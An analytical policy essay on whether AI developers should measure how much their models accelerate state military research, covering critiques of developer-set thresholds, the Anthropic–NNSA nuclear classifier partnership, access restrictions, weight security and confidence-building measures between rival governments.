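States control the largest means of violence. Pruet and colleagues report that the United States spent about $78.1 billion on defence research and development in 2016, more than seven times the combined total of the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They also think it plausible that companies now spend more on advanced AI than nearly any country spends on military research. Governments will therefore get help from an effort comparable in scale to their own, most of which they neither planned nor paid for.

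A faster weapons programme can also harm other countries even when everyone involved obeys the law. Suppose an elected government approves a new missile, its engineers use a model under a valid contract, and the model does exactly what they ask. A rival that expects to be overtaken might still attack, and the war would harm neighbouring countries that did nothing to start it. Monitoring for misuse would not detect this danger, because nobody misused the model. Developers already apply this kind of reasoning to AI self-improvement, which can be dangerous without a malicious user.

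Developers can also see what a model can do, and compare it with its predecessor, weeks or months before anyone outside has access. Pruet and colleagues liken developers' position to that of nuclear scientists early in the Cold War, whose technical advice governments needed to understand deterrence. Generous and colleagues call the time between a powerful model's creation and its spread a critical window, which may be just long enough to give decision-makers a useful warning.

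Pruet and colleagues think preparing for AI's effects on relations between states is at least as important as managing traditional cyber and biological risks. OpenAI published their paper but still does not track military research under its framework.

### Defence as a legitimate function

Governments have a duty to defend their citizens, and calling faster defence work "dangerous" seems to put an army's engineers in the same category as terrorists. Even Anthropic accepts some military uses that depend on speed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief asked the company whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official said Dario Amodei replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to allow missile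 defence.

However, developers already track abilities that have legitimate uses. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, described a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. The model found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, although the official who disclosed this said it had not necessarily been able to exploit them that quickly. Senator Mark Warner had made the stronger claim that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The agencies were using the model to protect themselves, but the same ability would help an attacker, and nobody concludes from its defensive use that developers should stop testing for it.

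The label "dangerous capability" still has a political drawback, because a government might cooperate more readily with the same tests if they were described as tests of "strategically significant" research.

### Companies as judges of governments

The Express Tribune's *Trump directs US agencies to toss Anthropic's AI* reports that, during its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted that choices about national defence were a matter for American law and not for a private supplier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, saw the issue as whether an American company can set the terms of service for its own products. That argument is a good defence of a company's right to refuse a customer, but it doesn't show that the company is good at judging which missile programme will lead to war. Pruet and colleagues write that AI companies "are not responsible for international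 security".

Developers also have commercial and political interests in whether state military research counts as a dangerous capability. Anthropic (2025) set up an advisory council of former senators and senior officials to help the United States and close allies maintain "enduring technological advantages". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that the company also entered a $100 million Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* reports that the proposal left targeting decisions to people and did not win. Even so, a company that bids for such work has a reason to see the acceleration of American military research as harmless.

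A developer can avoid much of this problem by only measuring what its model can do. If a model halves the time that experienced engineers need to redesign a component, the measured speedup is the same whichever government employs them. Someone must then decide whether that speedup is acceptable, and the developer is a poor choice to make that decision.

### The AI Now criticism

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argue more broadly against letting developers decide. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they object that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established defence safety standards with their own thresholds.

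They rely on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr separated the technical experts' job of estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be from society's job of deciding how much of that risk to tolerate. In a democracy, he thought, the experts' role ends with the estimate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life.

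Older safety standards turn such decisions into numbers that engineers can test. The strictest level of one widely used scale allows a protective system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and West find nothing comparable in frontier safety frameworks. In these frameworks, companies promise, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define the term precisely. Khlaaf and West add that company secrecy and military classification hide how developers test models and how armies use them.

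They also doubt that a government can learn much about a particular military use from general tests. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. By the same logic, a government could not use a model's score on drone software to estimate how much time the model saves a submarine programme.

Khlaaf and West's argument applies only partly to military research acceleration. They are mainly worried about unreliable AI inside military systems, and the standards they defend are meant to prevent accidents and unintended harm. A missile could meet all of those standards and still be developed early enough to frighten a rival into attacking. There is no established limit on acceleration, so developers who measured it would not be displacing one.

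Starr's proposed division of labour is still useful here. Developers would publish or hand over their estimates, including the uncertainty, and an accountable public body would decide how much speed-up called for a response. Khlaaf and West want civil society, legislatures and courts to take part in such decisions, but they concede that agreeing on tolerable risks can take years or decades, and models improve much faster than that. A national legislature would also represent only some of the people at risk, since people in the rival country and its neighbours do not elect it.

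### Publicity and copies

The weapons-engineering scores Anthropic released in September 2026 showed which of five models wrote the best software for striking a vehicle. A weapons laboratory could use such scores to choose a model, and a rival government might respond to them by speeding up its own work.

The first problem is smaller than it looks for a laboratory that already has access to the models, because its engineers can test them on their own tasks within days. Developers can also publish less detail, for example by reporting faster progress in undersea sensing without describing the sensor. Generous and colleagues note that warning about a class of threats is often easier than working out how to create one. The effect on rivals is harder to avoid. Pruet and colleagues say it is hard to know when revealing a secret capability is stabilising, and a vague public warning could be worse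 than either silence or a precise figure.

Safeguards also do not bind a state that owns or has copied the model. Generous and colleagues call model guardrails "notoriously brittle" and point out that the United States cannot control what other countries release. Anthropic quotes its chief executive's warning that the most dangerous model may be one "trained in secret" and given only to the Chinese military and security services. Anthropic's tests would not cover such a model.

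This seriously limits what safeguards can achieve, but it is less of a reason not to test. A navy that learns AI has doubled the speed of sonar research can start adapting, even if nobody can take the model away from its rival. Tests of public models also give a rough minimum for the capabilities a well-funded state could have. Anthropic plans to keep testing other developers' open models as a "reality check", and to develop tests that give early warning of military breakthroughs in areas such as space and undersea warfare.

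### The cost to other tests

Biological and cyber tests already strain developers' resources, and adding a new category could take people and attention away from those tests. The new category would mostly require different experts, since a missile trial wouldn't need virologists. But the same safety staff would have to organise all the tests, interpret the results and debate them in the weeks before a release.

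The objection is strong against running a full trial with 200 aerospace engineers for every model, especially when developers release new models every few months. It is much weaker against running a trial every year or two and using cheaper simulated tasks in between.

Testing models may also be the wrong use of the money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises workshops on whether AI could help people steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear plant. Because the main obstacle for an attacker is getting the material, the Forum suggests it may be better to test the security of nuclear sites than the models. Similarly, if a missile programme is limited by flight tests, an analyst could learn more about its pace by counting its test slots than by testing another model. A small budget might be best spent finding out which parts of weapons development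 are limited by desk work, and testing models only on those.

### Existing controls on conventional arms

Governments have regulated weapons for much longer than AI developers have. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987 and now with 35 members, restricts exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres and of the technology to make them. The Arms Trade Treaty covers international sales of conventional weapons. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use.

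These rules control who may buy a weapon and how an army may use it, but they do not limit how quickly a state develops its own weapons. If an American laboratory uses an American model to design an American missile, there is no export to license. Legal reviewers could also approve each of ten new missiles without considering that all ten were developed in the time it used to take to develop two.

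The officials who run these controls know far more about missiles than AI developers do, which is a good reason to send them the test results but not a reason to skip the tests.

### Possible responses to a positive finding

Suppose a well-run trial finds that a new model halves the time experienced engineers need for missile design work. The table lists six possible responses, several of which could be combined.

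| Response | Who acts | What the finding would trigger | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tracking without a threshold | Developers and outside evaluators | A published estimate and further study | Nobody responds, or rivals respond by racing |
| Classified tests | The developer and government weapons laboratories | Secret follow-up tests, then new safeguards | The government keeps the result and exploits the speed-up |
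| Confidential notice | The developer | A government review of its defences before release | Only one government learns of the danger |
| Limits on access | The developer, or its government by order | Missile design help for approved users only | Similar models remain available |
| Stronger security for weights | The developer | Better protection against theft by states | The theft has already happened |
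| Exchange between rivals | Governments, with help from scientists | Talks before either side fields new weapons | Neither side can check what the other reports |

### Tracking without thresholds

Public tracking is the least demanding option for developers, because they would not have to decide how much acceleration is too much. They could publish the speed-up for each generation of models as a range, and governments and researchers could draw their own conclusions.

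Pruet and colleagues propose tracking countries' computing resources in a similar way. One of their measures, National Inference Compute, is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. Another, Compute Mobilization Latency, is how long a country's computers take to become available after its government decides to use them for a national purpose.

Suppose one country can produce 10 units of output a day but needs 90 days to redirect its computers, while a rival can produce 3 units a day after 5 days. Once both have started, their totals after *t* days are 10(*t* − 90) and 3(*t* − 5). The first country does not catch up until about day 126, so its higher output would be little use in a short crisis. These measures could show which government is able to run a huge automated search for new weapons, but not whether it is doing so or whether the search would find anything.

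### The nuclear precedent

The best precedent for classified tests is Anthropic's work with the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency. In April 2024 NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in a top-secret environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

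After a year of tests, the NNSA and Anthropic started building a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, the NNSA could not share everything it knew, so it drew up a list of warning signs that it could share, and the company's staff turned the list into the classifier. Because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, it generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 per cent.

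Those figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2), so if there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have a 1 in 11 chance of flagging none of those 80, but it could produce many false alarms in real traffic. When Anthropic tried the classifier on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarised flagged conversations together, recognised these as harmless.

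Anthropic suggests that other areas of national security could copy the partnership. Its method of sharing information would probably work well for missile engineering. The NNSA's specialists could test a model on secret design problems and give the developer only a short verdict, such as whether the model at least halved the time needed.

The classifier would transfer less well. It separates people interested in nuclear weapons from people interested in reactors or medicine, but a missile engineer at an approved laboratory asks about missiles as part of the job. The NNSA also wants its own laboratories to work faster. Anthropic (2025) announced in July that one of them, Lawrence Livermore, would make Claude available to about 10,000 staff for work that includes nuclear deterrence. A positive finding might therefore lead the agency to buy more access without adding safeguards.

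Politics can also interrupt such a partnership. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic after President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology. The dispute had nothing to do with nuclear testing. A partnership that included several developers and was funded independently of other contracts would be harder to disrupt.

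### Notice and limits on access

A developer could also tell its government privately about the finding before releasing the model. It could do so through the US government's voluntary early-access scheme, though the scheme's threshold covers only cyber capabilities. Officials would then have time to assess which of their defences a faster missile programme would weaken. But they might classify the finding and keep it from allies, and neighbouring countries would then learn nothing.

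The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models shows how badly a government can react to a warning. To comply, Anthropic disabled the models for every customer, although it did not think the government's concern justified the order. Sources told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that fast-moving technology and personal hostility had led to a hasty "blunt instrument". A White House official said the government's "hands were tied". If developers expect a confidential notice to end this way, they have a strong incentive not to run the test.

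Limits on access can also burden legitimate users without holding back adversaries. According to the Associated Press, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders were losing tools while adversaries advanced. A developer that restricted help with missile design would face the same complaint from civilian aerospace companies. The restriction makes most sense when the model is well ahead of open alternatives on the task, so the developer should test those alternatives first.

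### Security before the test

Of the responses to a positive result, only stronger protection for the model's weights is nearly useless if it starts afterward. By the time the trial ends, the developer has had the model for months, and a spy may already have copied it. A developer that takes the possibility of a positive result seriously has to secure the model before testing begins.

The expense of protection against theft is easier to justify than that of a missile trial because the same protection also keeps biological and cyber capabilities from thieves. But it does not restrict a government with lawful access, and it can widen the gap between that government's laboratories and a rival's, which may alarm the rival.

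### Exchange between rivals

Rival governments could share information without agreeing to limit anything. Fujimoto and Benz call such steps confidence-building measures and think they may suit the present situation better than arms control, since countries are still working out what they want from military AI. Generous and colleagues suggest measures covering the capabilities and deployment of AI systems, along with agreed rules on attacking AI infrastructure.

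Verification would be the main weakness. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal inspection system after decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the fact that nearly all the technology has peaceful uses. They expect verification to be even harder for military AI. They also report the objection that openness can expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and the more radical claim that successful arms control sometimes makes war more likely by disturbing the balance of power.

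Fujimoto and Benz recommend forums like the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics. In such a forum, American and Chinese researchers could start by agreeing on an unclassified engineering task and each measuring how much the same open model speeds it up. If the two groups found similar speed-ups, such as 1.3 and 1.4 times, both would have some reason to trust the method. Each government could then apply it privately to its own models, but its rival would have to trust any result it chose to report.
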